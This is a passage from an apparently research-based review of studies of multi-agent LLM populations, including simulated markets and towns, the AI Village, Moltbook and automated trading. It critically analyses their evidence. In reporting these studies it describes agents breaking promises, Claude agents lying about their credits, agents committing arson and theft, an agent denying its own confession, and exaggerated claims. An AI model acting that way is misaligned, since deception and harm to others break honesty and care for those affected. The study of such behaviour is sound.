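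When agents received the three best matches directly, those running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60–100% of the time and the third hardly ever. Even in its most balanced test, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Customers lose out only to the extent that later offers are better. If sellers learned about the bias, they could gain more by answering quickly than by charging less. The agents in this market did not learn from past sales, so the experiment could not show whether sellers would start competing on speed.

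Bansal and colleagues also report that performance falls as each shopping agent receives more search results. In the larger market, raising the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted far more but did not get better results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with longer lists talk to more unsuitable businesses and then accept their early offers.

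This looks mainly like a weakness of individual agents, similar to the trouble most models had with long lists in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment. A single shopper with a long list could make the same mistake in a small market. Testing for an effect of market size itself would require changing the number of buyers and sellers while keeping the list the same length.

### Agents that need energy to keep running

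In *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026), six identical agents, running on either GPT or DeepSeek, share a simulated world for up to 25 days. They are given no roles as buyers or sellers and no economic strategy. Each starts with 38 units of energy, loses 3 per day and 0.08 for each call to its language model, and shuts down permanently at zero. Three computer security puzzles become available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units to an agent that has access to them and solves them. The agents can also send messages, hold elections and transfer energy.

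In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, agents made 86 transfers. Thirty of these kept the recipient running when it could not otherwise have paid its next daily charge. Agents also made loans, and they promised access to puzzles in return for votes. One candidate promised a supporter a puzzle but, after winning the election, gave all three puzzles to other agents. It later admitted breaking the promise.

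In half of these worlds the elected leader assigned the puzzles, and in the other half the program assigned them at random, regardless of who won the election. Giving the leader this power increased inequality, mostly in energy, by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also reduced the number of days on which puzzles went unassigned.

The economy was very small. Agents solved 62 puzzles, about five per world, and earned 944 units of energy, compared with the 2,736 they had at the start. The average agent ran for 11 of the 25 days. Most of the energy the agents consumed came from their initial supply, and they transferred less than 4% of all the energy they ever had.

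Zhang and Shang then deleted the instruction to survive, which made little difference to how often agents kept one another running. When they made energy a number that no longer affected whether an agent could continue, transfers across four matched worlds fell from 41 to 1. Almost the entire drop came from the two GPT worlds, because the DeepSeek agents had made hardly any transfers before. Promises of access to puzzles increased only among DeepSeek agents, which also had more time to make them because no agents shut down. As in the pricing experiments, the choice of model affected which economic relations appeared.

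Agents made no transfers in a separate world without puzzles, and Zhang and Shang conclude that trade needed production. One world is weak evidence, since 2 of the 12 worlds with puzzles had no transfers either. The agents without puzzles also still had energy left when they reached a limit on model calls and shut down, so they may have made no transfers because none of them was short of energy.

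### How much the environment had built in

Zhang and Shang acknowledge that their minimal conditions still include work, scarcity, accounts, transfers and collective choice. Energy could already be counted and transferred, so the agents did not have to invent money. They did not have to establish property either, because the program prevented theft. Production was a task with a posted reward, and elections were built into the environment.

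Loans and votes in exchange for puzzles were not built in. A text search for promises found 169 candidates, but many were only requests or hypothetical remarks. Zhang and Shang checked messages against the program's records of votes, assignments and transfers, and counted 54 promises of access across all 24 worlds with puzzles. This check partly answers La Malfa and colleagues' complaint that researchers report whatever behaviour they find notable.

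The agents' creativity is harder to judge. Language models are trained on many descriptions of loans and political bargains, so agents can use economic ideas without being given economic instructions. Testing a single agent among scripted partners would help separate the effects of training from those of interaction. If that agent immediately offered loans, the idea of lending would have come from its training rather than from interaction within the population.

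The rules also stayed fixed. Zhang and Shang's agents could choose a leader and bargain over puzzles, but they could not change the leader's powers, the rewards or the daily charge. In *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) rank simulated economies by how much of each economy can change from within, and find that those whose institutions evolve are still rare.

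## Long-running simulated societies

Zhang and Shang's agents had puzzles to solve and limited energy. Other researchers give each agent a memory and a role, place the agents in a shared world with few or no tasks, and record what happens. These simulations are expensive, so researchers may run each one only once.

### Smallville

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built a simulated town called Smallville with 25 agents that ran on ChatGPT. Each agent started with a paragraph about its job and relationships. The program kept a plain-English record of everything the agent observed. When the agent had to act, the program retrieved the most recent, important and relevant entries. It also prompted the model to draw general conclusions from these entries, a step called reflection, and to plan the agent's day. The program added the reflections and plans to the record, so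 they shaped later behaviour.

Park and colleagues gave an agent called Isabella the idea of hosting a Valentine's Day party but did not script the invitations. At the start, only Isabella knew about the party. After two simulated days, 12 other agents had heard about it, and some turned up. To rule out agents that only claimed to know, the researchers asked each agent about the party and checked its answer against a conversation in its memory.

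Park and colleagues also had 100 people rank agents' interview answers by how believable they were. The answers became less believable as they removed access to reflections, then plans, then observations. But every version drew on memories from the same two-day run. They did not rerun the town without each part, because the runs would have diverged and become hard to compare. The test therefore shows what reflection adds to an agent's answers, but not whether news of a party would spread without it.

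### Project Sid

*Project Sid* (2024), a report by the company Altera, describes larger populations in the video game Minecraft. Each agent had ten modules that ran simultaneously and handled functions such as speech, memory and goals. A central controller made the main decisions and passed them to the other modules, so that an agent's actions would match what it said, such as a promise to give someone a pickaxe. The runs lasted from 20 minutes to a few hours.

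In one experiment, 30 agents had the same personality and the same goal of building an efficient village. They formed impressions of one another and kept writing themselves new goals, which GPT-4o later sorted into roles such as farmer, guard and engineer. Most agents kept their roles and acted accordingly, with fishers making rods and boats and guards making fences. When Altera removed the module for forming impressions, the roles became similar and did not last. Each version ran three times.

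Altera inferred agents' roles from their written goals, which the removed module helps them write. Removing it may therefore have changed how the agents described their work more than the work itself. Comparing their actions with and without the module would show how much the work changed. The prompt also influenced which jobs appeared. Agents knew from the start where the farm and the mine were, and scouts and strategists appeared only when the goal was a martial village.

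A second experiment gives better evidence of influence between agents. Twenty-five agents had to pay 20% of their possessions in tax, while three others campaigned for or against taxation. Halfway through, the agents voted on amendments to the tax law. Payments rose after the vote when the campaigners favoured tax and fell when they opposed it, across four runs of each kind. In one run, the new law set a rate of 5–10%, and average payments dropped to 9%. When Altera kept the law fixed regardless of the vote, payments did not change. The campaigners therefore seem to have affected payments by changing the law rather than by persuading agents to ignore it.

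Altera's claims about culture rest on a single run with 500 agents. Different towns took up different topics, such as ecology in one and pranks in another. Twenty agents acted as priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion. The number of converts rose for more than two hours, but it could not have fallen, because Altera counted any agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a convert for the rest of the run.

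### Emergence World

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran simulated towns for up to 15 days of real time. The results come from the company that built the simulation, Emergence AI, which Fortune (2026) describes as an enterprise AI startup. Each town had ten agents, more than 40 locations, live news and New York's weather. The agents had over 120 tools, which let them talk, publish blog posts, run code, search the internet and pay each other, but also punch, steal and set fire to buildings. Proposals passed with 70% support and could change the constitution, move money, or create and delete agents.

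An agent died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned mainly by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. Crimes were against the rules but carried no penalty.

All five towns had the same roles, rules and starting resources. Four each used a different language model, and the fifth mixed all four. The crime totals in the table come from Emergence AI's own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

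| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within about 4 days) | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |

The paper's exact counts are unreliable. Its figures for individual agents' crimes in the mixed town add up to 237, not the reported total of 352, and it gives one agent's arson count as 28 in one place and 56 in another.

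The figures do not support the conclusion that crime destroyed the Grok town. Gemini's ten agents committed 683 crimes over 15 days, about 4.6 per agent per day, and all of them survived. Grok's agents committed 183 over four days, which is about the same rate, or somewhat higher because some agents died early. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they died because they failed to do what was needed to stay alive.

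The Claude town was peaceful, but its agents sometimes lied. Akkil and colleagues checked suspected lies against payment records and confirmed 18 cases in which Claude agents misled others about their resources, typically by claiming to have no credits left. This was the highest count of any town, but many of the cases were repeats of one story told to several agents, and the agents also had more time to lie because they all survived.

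Claude agents cast 98% of their votes in favour of proposals, which Emergence AI interprets as rubber-stamping. The voting rules may partly explain the high approval rate. The proposer counted as one vote in favour, so a proposal passed automatically once six others supported it. The agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of 5.7 per proposal, so many opponents may never have had a chance to vote. A bias shared by all ten copies of the model could also explain some of the agreement.

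### Whether behaviour spreads between agents

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's conduct depends partly on the agents around it, an effect they call normative drift. As evidence, they compare the share of each model's actions that broke the rules.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

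They attribute the large drop for Grok to the restraint of a law-abiding majority, although elsewhere they say the mixed town's majority often broke the rules. A difference in roles could also explain the drop. Grok agents filled all ten roles in their own town but only three in the mixed one. Two of the agents that fought on the first day in the Grok town, Anchor and Flora, ran on Gemini in the mixed town. A fairer test would compare the same three roles in both towns.

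The increase for Claude comes from one agent, Kade. After Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, its only violations in 4,122 actions. Kade had committed none in 1,826 actions in the Claude town, but an agent with the same violation rate would go that long without one about a quarter of the time. The other nine agents in the Claude town also committed no crimes, so provocation is a more likely explanation than luck. But Kade may have been equally ready to retaliate in both towns and had no reason to do so in the peaceful one, whereas Emergence AI presents the increase as a case of learning bad norms from neighbours.

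Helpful acts might spread too. In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Akkil says that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crimes cascade in the same way. The article gives no figures. The pattern in hugging could also arise because agents in the same place react to the same event, or because every agent's prompt encouraged hugging. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare agents that had just been hugged with agents that were nearby at the time but had not been.

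The published logs show that crimes can provoke more crimes. In the Grok town, an agent called Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor hit back within the same minute. But this is retaliation between two agents, whereas a cascade would require victims to attack others who had done nothing to them. The mixed town is not good evidence that restraint spreads, either. Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime there may have levelled off because the population restrained itself, but according to Emergence AI, it levelled off when seven of the ten agents died.

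### The AI Village

In the AI Village, run by the non-profit AI Digest, agents from several developers each control a computer with internet access instead of living in a simulated town. They communicate by group chat, email and shared documents. They pursue open-ended goals for one to three weeks at a time, such as reducing global poverty or setting up online shops. People can watch, and the organisers sometimes step in.

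The Village started in 2025 with four agents that ran for two hours a day. Shaastra counted 15 agents in June 2026. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, reports 27 agents that run for eight hours a day. Kozobarich compares the Village to a field site, not a controlled experiment.

Agents have repeatedly added to a plan until it became unworkable. In one case, they had a tool for asking people to carry out physical tasks. One agent proposed an artwork visible from space, and another scaled it down to a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, the agents had praised the idea and expanded it into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard. Each addition made some sense given the previous one. This is positive feedback with nothing to counteract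 it, since no agent gained by objecting.

Agents also treat agreement as evidence. In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the group it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped message, but the group still came to doubt its own records, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised. On another occasion, agents spent a day looking for a document that did not exist. When the organisers told them so, the agents took this as an attempt to deny their shared experience.

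Claims can become exaggerated as agents repeat them. The charity Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection of a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. The agents recorded the reply as proof that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that the charity used the tool to check more than 100 million people.

The Village's memory design helps explain such errors. After 40 actions, an agent has to decide what to add to its memory file, and it condenses the file when it gets too long. The next session starts from the condensed version, which may keep the conclusion "I verified this" but lose the doubts and the evidence. Other agents then read the claim and build on it. Errors can build up similarly when language models train on one another's uncorrected errors, but here they accumulate in notes while the models stay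 the same. Giving agents a way to search the Village's history did not solve the problem because they seldom used it.

These patterns appeared while agents pursued different goals, which makes them more credible than a single incident. Similar behaviour occurs elsewhere. According to Kozobarich, agents in an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall expanded a 200-word constitution to nearly 10,000 words and spent more time on procedure than on policy. In a controlled test of false memories, agents adopted false claims after reading group discussions that supported them. But Kozobarich does not count how often agents in the Village agreed on something true or stopped planning in time, so the essay cannot show how common the failures are. The agents' models and working hours also changed as the Village grew, so its growth cannot show how group size affects behaviour.

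### Repeated runs and removed components

Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each type of town several times, without giving the number, and got broadly the same outcome. They report one representative run of each. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) state in *Guardrails Between Agents* that there was only one run per model. Either way, each published comparison is between one town and another.

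The five towns produced 70,489 recorded actions, but these are not independent observations. A theft on the first day can start a feud that lasts for weeks, so a whole run counts as one observation of how such a town develops. Suppose that towns run on either of two models have a 50% chance of losing most of their agents. If each model is run once, the outcomes will differ half the time, even though the risk is the same. If the true chance of such a collapse were only 37%, three runs out of three would still collapse about 5% of the time.

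For the same reason, the five runs cannot show that towns tend toward a few stable states, as Akkil and colleagues suggest. They say the outcomes cluster, but they gave the five towns five different labels. To show that a state is stable, they would need to start several towns under different conditions and find that they all reach it, or disturb a town in that state and find that it returns.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who work for another company, CoordX, rebuilt Emergence World to test their own system for enforcing rules, and ran the town both with and without it. The original program was not public and the Grok model had been retired, so they used a newer Grok model, fewer tools and a clock that ran five times faster, and adjusted the rules until the town turned violent. Their results therefore cannot confirm or refute the original ones, but they show how much towns with the same setup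 can differ. The first three runs without enforcement had 33, 4 and 0 crimes. Seven agents survived the run with 33 crimes, and only two or three survived each of the others. They also examined the original logs and concluded that agents there seemed to have died from lack of energy, not from violence.

The reruns also show how much a single prompt can matter. In two of the studies, which included towns with and without enforcement, Anchor committed 86–90% of all crimes. Its role description includes an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and lists physical confrontations as one possible method. But the effect depends on the model. With the same description, Anchor proposed a law on testable research claims in the Claude town, and in the mixed town it committed only 3 of the 237 crimes that Akkil and colleagues attribute to individual agents. A high crime rate in a Grok town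 may therefore reflect how Grok interprets one character rather than a general tendency among Grok agents.

The prompt also told agents that they could gain influence by intimidating or punching others, which seems like an incentive for crime. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' version, influence determined how much agents earned from work. To test this similar incentive, they removed the effects of influence. Crime fell in three of six matched pairs of runs and rose in the other three, but runs varied so much that six pairs could reveal only a large effect. Changing the instructions had a clearer effect in TerraLingua, another simulated society. When its researchers encouraged agents to make more original things, the agents did, but they spent less effort gathering resources and the society became less stable.

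Researchers can copy a simulated society and rerun it, which historians cannot do with a real one. They could save a town on its tenth day, restart it 20 times from the same memories, and see how often it ends the same way. They could then delete one agent's memory of a theft, or replace one role description, and restart the town another 20 times. The first set of runs would measure how much the outcome varies by chance, and comparing the second set with the first would show whether that memory or role affects it.

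## Observed populations: automated markets and the Moltbook network

Researchers can't restart deployed agents as they can a simulated town, so they have to work from the record of a single run. Some records identify every participant, while others leave it unclear whether a program or a person was acting.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down about 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. Programs did much of the trading, and although they had no language models, they were AI agents in the broad sense. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the start of the sequence to the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

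| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | The price falls about 3%. High-frequency traders, which had been buying, sell about 2,000 contracts |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7% |
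| 2:45:28 | The exchange's automatic safeguard halts E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:51 | The selling program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts. High-frequency traders, which buy and sell within seconds and avoid large holdings, bought some of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. Each resale counted as trading volume, so the program's own sales led it to sell faster, a form of positive feedback, even though few new buyers had arrived. For example, if volume rises from 20,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute, a 9% rule raises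 sales from 1,800 to 4,500.

The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many trading programs paused because prices had moved beyond their safety limits, which left few serious offers to buy or sell. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from where they had been moments earlier, some at a cent a share and others at $100,000.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) compared E-mini trades by more than 15,000 accounts that day with trades from the previous three days. It classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and found that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell, so the crash did not require any of them to malfunction. These traders quickly resold what they bought, which was harmless on ordinary days but made them poor buyers for an order many times larger than the few thousand contracts they would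 hold.

The cause of the crash remains disputed. CME Group, which runs the exchange, objected that the fund company's orders made up less than 9% of trading while the program ran, and that it sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. The regulators' figures are consistent with this, since the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by the time of the halt. But the program's share of total volume understates its effect, because much of that volume was traders passing contracts back and forth, while the program only sold.

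In 2015 the US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing, in 2016. But according to the authorities' own complaint, he had switched off his program at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, think spoofing is very unlikely to have caused the crash, and attribute it to the large sale in an already unsettled market. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, point to a breakdown in arbitrage, the trading that normally keeps the prices of closely related assets in line. This breakdown would have left E-mini buyers to absorb the selling without help from other markets.

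Most of these explanations are compatible, because a large order, thin demand and fast reselling could all have been necessary. One afternoon's trading is not enough evidence to determine which of them were necessary. The recovery came after the five-second halt, but the halt may not have caused it.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

A study of many local markets can support stronger conclusions than a study of one crash. German petrol stations must report every price change to a central authority, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) used these records to study what happened to margins (the price minus the wholesale cost).

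Assad and colleagues did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to rivals. Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, for example because they expect demand to grow. The researchers therefore used adoption by other stations of the same brand to predict whether a station would adopt. A decision at the brand's headquarters affects the station but is unlikely to depend on conditions in one town.

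Margins rose by about 9% on average at stations that adopted the software and had local competitors, but did not rise at adopters without competitors. In areas with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it, but rose by 28% if both did. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, adopters without competitors should have benefited too.

The increase took about a year to appear, which would fit programs that gradually learn not to undercut each other, as in the laboratory pricing experiments. But Assad and colleagues could not see inside the software, so they could not tell whether it punished price cuts or merely avoided making them. They also could not tell whether both stations had the same supplier. If the margin is 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase raises the price drivers pay by only a little over 2 cents a litre.

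### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. As on Reddit, agents post in topic communities, comment and vote. They run on OpenClaw, an open-source program on the owner's computer that activates a language model at regular intervals. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), at each of these "heartbeats" the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it, checking the feed and possibly commenting on a post or writing one of its own. Owners also choose their agent's personality and can tell it to post at any time.

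*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed Moltbook's first eight months, up to 6 October 2026. TheVM dataset contains almost 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 active agents. Moltbook had reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 around the launch, then fell by more than 90%.

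Aggregate activity on Moltbook resembles that of human networks in several ways. It is heavy-tailed, meaning that most posts attract little discussion and a few attract an enormous amount. Among posts with at least 100 comments, posts become about 17 times rarer with each tenfold increase in comments, according to the fitted curve. On Reddit they become five to eight times rarer, so very large discussions are relatively more common there. Attention fades at a rate close to that on Twitter, with a ten-hour-old post gaining comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Posts from seven different months followed nearly the same curve.

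Posts with ten times as many comments have about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook, where average upvotes grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79. De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations for this gap. Downvotes are too rare to account for it, at only 0.31% of votes. Comments keep arriving slightly longer than votes, but after a day a typical post already has over 98% of the comments and upvotes it will have after three days. Neither the post author's reputation nor the amount of disagreement in the comments explained the gap.

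Zerhoudi and colleagues offer a simpler reason for the scarcity of votes, which is that the heartbeat checklist included commenting but not upvoting. This could explain why agents vote less overall, but a uniform reluctance to vote would lower the votes on small and large discussions by the same proportion. Repeated comments are another possible cause that the four tests did not cover. An agent can comment on a post many times but is presumably meant to vote only once, so upvotes would lag behind comments if agents comment more often in larger discussions. The spam filter in the eight-month study does not rule this out, because its limit on repeat commenters applies only above an average of five comments per agent.

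### Many comments, little conversation

Agents on Moltbook comment a great deal but rarely talk with one another. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied the network's first nine days and found that 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors whose posts received comments never joined the discussion.

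Estimates of how flat the discussions are depend on which discussions researchers count. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that no comment received a reply in 85.6% of discussions, but the typical discussion in their study had just two participants, and their main data collection missed some nested replies. De Marzo and colleagues put the figure at 13.2%, counting only discussions with at least 25 comments. Both figures are compatible with the finding that larger discussions are wider but hardly any deeper. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies typically had three comments.

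Estimates of reciprocity, the share of links between agents that go both ways, vary even more. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that almost 20% of links were returned, while *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) found about 1%.

| Study | Days covered | Links between agents | Links returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 3.5 | 70,145 | 19.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 | 148,273 | 4.1% |
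| Ning Li | About 10 | 68,207 | 1.1% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 | 1,151,825 | 3.3% |

The network's growth probably explains part of the difference, because two agents were more likely to meet again when about 6,000 were active than when 100,000 were. Missing data also matter. If a collection randomly misses half of all links, about half of the returned links it contains will look unreturned. Ning Li's collection must lack many links, because Li recorded fewer in ten days than Holtz did in three and a half, even though Moltbook was growing rapidly. In the extended version of Li's collection, 39% of comments have no author name.

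The usual comparison with people is also loose, because the 22% reciprocity that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite for Twitter measures who follows whom, not who replies. Hou and Ji (2026) used a fairer baseline in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*. They randomly reassigned who replied to whom, while keeping the number of agents each one replied to and heard from the same. Mutual exchanges were rarer in the real network than in the reshuffled ones, so unequal activity alone does not explain why agents so seldom answer one another.

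### Whether agents learn from one another

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents adapt to what happens on Moltbook. They took ten consecutive posts by one agent, picked out those with the most and fewest votes, and checked whether its next ten posts were closer in meaning to the popular ones. The next ten were no closer than when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. They also compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post. Its later posts did not become more similar to that post than to a random post from the same day.

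The test with votes is the weaker one. More than half of all posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had no upvotes, so the ranking of an agent's posts was often close to arbitrary and gave the agent little to learn from. The comparison before and after a comment does not have this problem, but it averages 20 posts on each side and could miss a brief influence.

*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) argues that Moltbook agents have no lasting way to store and retrieve what other agents tell them. If so, a relevant reply may be only a likely continuation of the text given to the model, and Moltbook agents would be less adaptive than the agents in Smallville, which had a lasting memory.

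Li and colleagues also describe Moltbook as a dynamic equilibrium. The average meaning of a day's posts soon stopped changing much, but individual posts stayed diverse, phrases kept appearing and disappearing, and the agents that received the most attention changed from day to day. The steady average is weak evidence of self-organisation, because the average of tens of thousands of posts would barely move even if every agent wrote without reading anything. In the El Farol problem, by contrast, negative feedback keeps attendance steady.

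Moltbook's instructions seem to influence agents more than the agents influence each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived versions of the instruction files with activity before and after each change. On 14 February, for example, new instructions told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the main community, and the number of such posts there fell by 83%. Total posting also fell, so their share of posts dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%.

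Another of their examples is less convincing. On 8 February, Moltbook limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments on their first day, and average first-day activity fell by 88%. But the figures imply that comments per new agent fell from about 29 to 0.4, far below the limit, while posts stayed at about 3.6, above the limit of three. A limit of 20 comments cannot by itself explain why new agents almost stopped commenting. A few days later, agents were posting in bulk and hardly commenting, so a different kind of agent may have been joining.

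### Telling agents from their owners

Moltbook became famous for stories that seemed to show agents developing their own culture. The agents discussed their consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos against humanity. Zhang and colleagues write that governments, economies and religion emerged spontaneously within days. Their main evidence for governments and economies is a count of posts and comments containing related keywords, which shows that agents wrote about government but doesn't show that they had one.

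Ning Li tried to determine who was behind such posts by looking at their timing. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, whereas an owner can prompt it at any moment. The measure is the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an agent's posts:

*CV* = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

An agent that posts every four hours has a *CV* of 0. If the gaps are half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14 hours, the average is still four hours, but the *CV* is about 1.4. Li counts agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

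Only 9,838 of 55,932 authors had the five posts needed for this classification. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. A version of the paper from five days earlier covered fewer days, required only three posts and put the autonomous share at 26.5%.

Li then looked for the first author of each of six viral themes. Crustafarianism, cryptocurrency promotion and talk of consciousness started with irregular posters. The first manifesto against humanity came from an agent in the unclear range. The phrase "my human" echoed Moltbook's instructions, and the origin of claims about a secret language was uncertain. No theme started with a clearly autonomous agent, and Li concludes that people drove most of the viral stories.

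The timing of the first posts is weaker evidence than it seems, because timing data were available for only four of the six first authors. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, a random sample of four would contain no autonomous agents about half the time.

Irregular timing can also occur without a person's involvement. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active long-running agents, although many acted at intervals of less than a minute, a pace no person could sustain. Their figures include comments, which Li leaves out, but they show that automated activity can come in bursts. The standard heartbeat also changed from every few hours to every 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of the period Li studied, so even an agent that followed every instruction would have acted at uneven intervals.

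A security breach that shut Moltbook down for about two days could distort the measure too. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, and the shutdown adds one gap of 44 hours to 20 normal ones. Its *CV* rises from 0 to about 1.4, so the agent would count as human-influenced unless the calculation leaves out that gap.

Li treats the shutdown as the main check on the method, because owners had to log their agents in again afterwards. Among authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li takes as a sign that agents under human control returned first. Li also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, but attributes this rise to autonomous agents returning before people did, which contradicts the first explanation.

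The viral themes became rarer after the restart. Manifestos against humanity fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%, and posts about consciousness from 10.2% to 4.0%. This is consistent with owners having stopped prompting them, but fading novelty could also explain it. Use of the phrase "my human" fell almost fourfold, although Li attributes that phrase to the platform's instructions and not to owners' prompts.

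Other evidence supports the conclusion. 404 Media found that people could post as any agent through the exposed database. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most popular screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist. People probably started or staged many of the famous episodes, but the timing method cannot show how many.

Timing also can't show whether an agent's ideas came from its owner. An owner might write a personality file that tells an agent to preach, then leave it running. The agent would post regularly and count as autonomous, even though a person came up with the religion. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, and inferred that owners use most agents interactively. But OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer, so an agent may also stop posting because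 its owner closed the laptop.

### Why human-like statistics prove little

De Marzo and colleagues interpret the heavy tails and fading attention on Moltbook as signs of complex collective behaviour like that of people. Holtz warns against inferring social exchange from such patterns. In the first three and a half days, a chain of fewer than three links typically connected any two agents, as in human networks. But short chains and heavy tails also occur in many systems where nobody converses. In the same data, 93.5% of comments received no reply, and 34.1% of messages were exact copies of others.

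Flooding by a few accounts can also produce a heavy tail. Ning Li found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments collected in the first ten days, nearly all of them on 5 February. When several of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a single operator with a script. Because of such flooding, 0.8% of posts in the eight-month study held about half of all stored comments. De Marzo and colleagues excluded these posts, so flooding on that scale does not explain their results.

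Simple copying can also produce such patterns. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied about 1,200 short-lived agents that left notes for one another on a small public wiki. The only overview of the wiki was a list of recent edits. In their model, when an agent writes on a page for the first time, there is a 26% chance that it creates the page. Otherwise, it picks one of the last 100 edits at random and writes on the page where that edit was made. Writing on a page puts it back at the top of the list, which makes other agents more likely to pick it.

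| Agents who wrote on the page | Share of pages, model | Share of pages, observed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 19% | 21% |
| At least 10 | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| At least 20 | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| At least 40 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The model contains no friendships, reputations or judgements of quality, yet it comes close to reproducing the observed heavy tail. The real agents also responded much more to how visible a page currently was than to how many agents had used it before. A heavy tail on Moltbook could likewise come from a feed that keeps showing active posts, whether or not agents care what the posts are about.

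The wiki also helps explain why Moltbook agents seem not to learn from each other. When a page and the recent edits elsewhere favoured different ways of writing the same thing, agents followed the page, which they could see, 72% of the time. Li and colleagues looked for influence on posts that agents wrote later, when the earlier text may no longer have been in view. Language model agents may therefore copy readily but retain little of what they copy, so that conventions persist in the shared page rather than in the agents.

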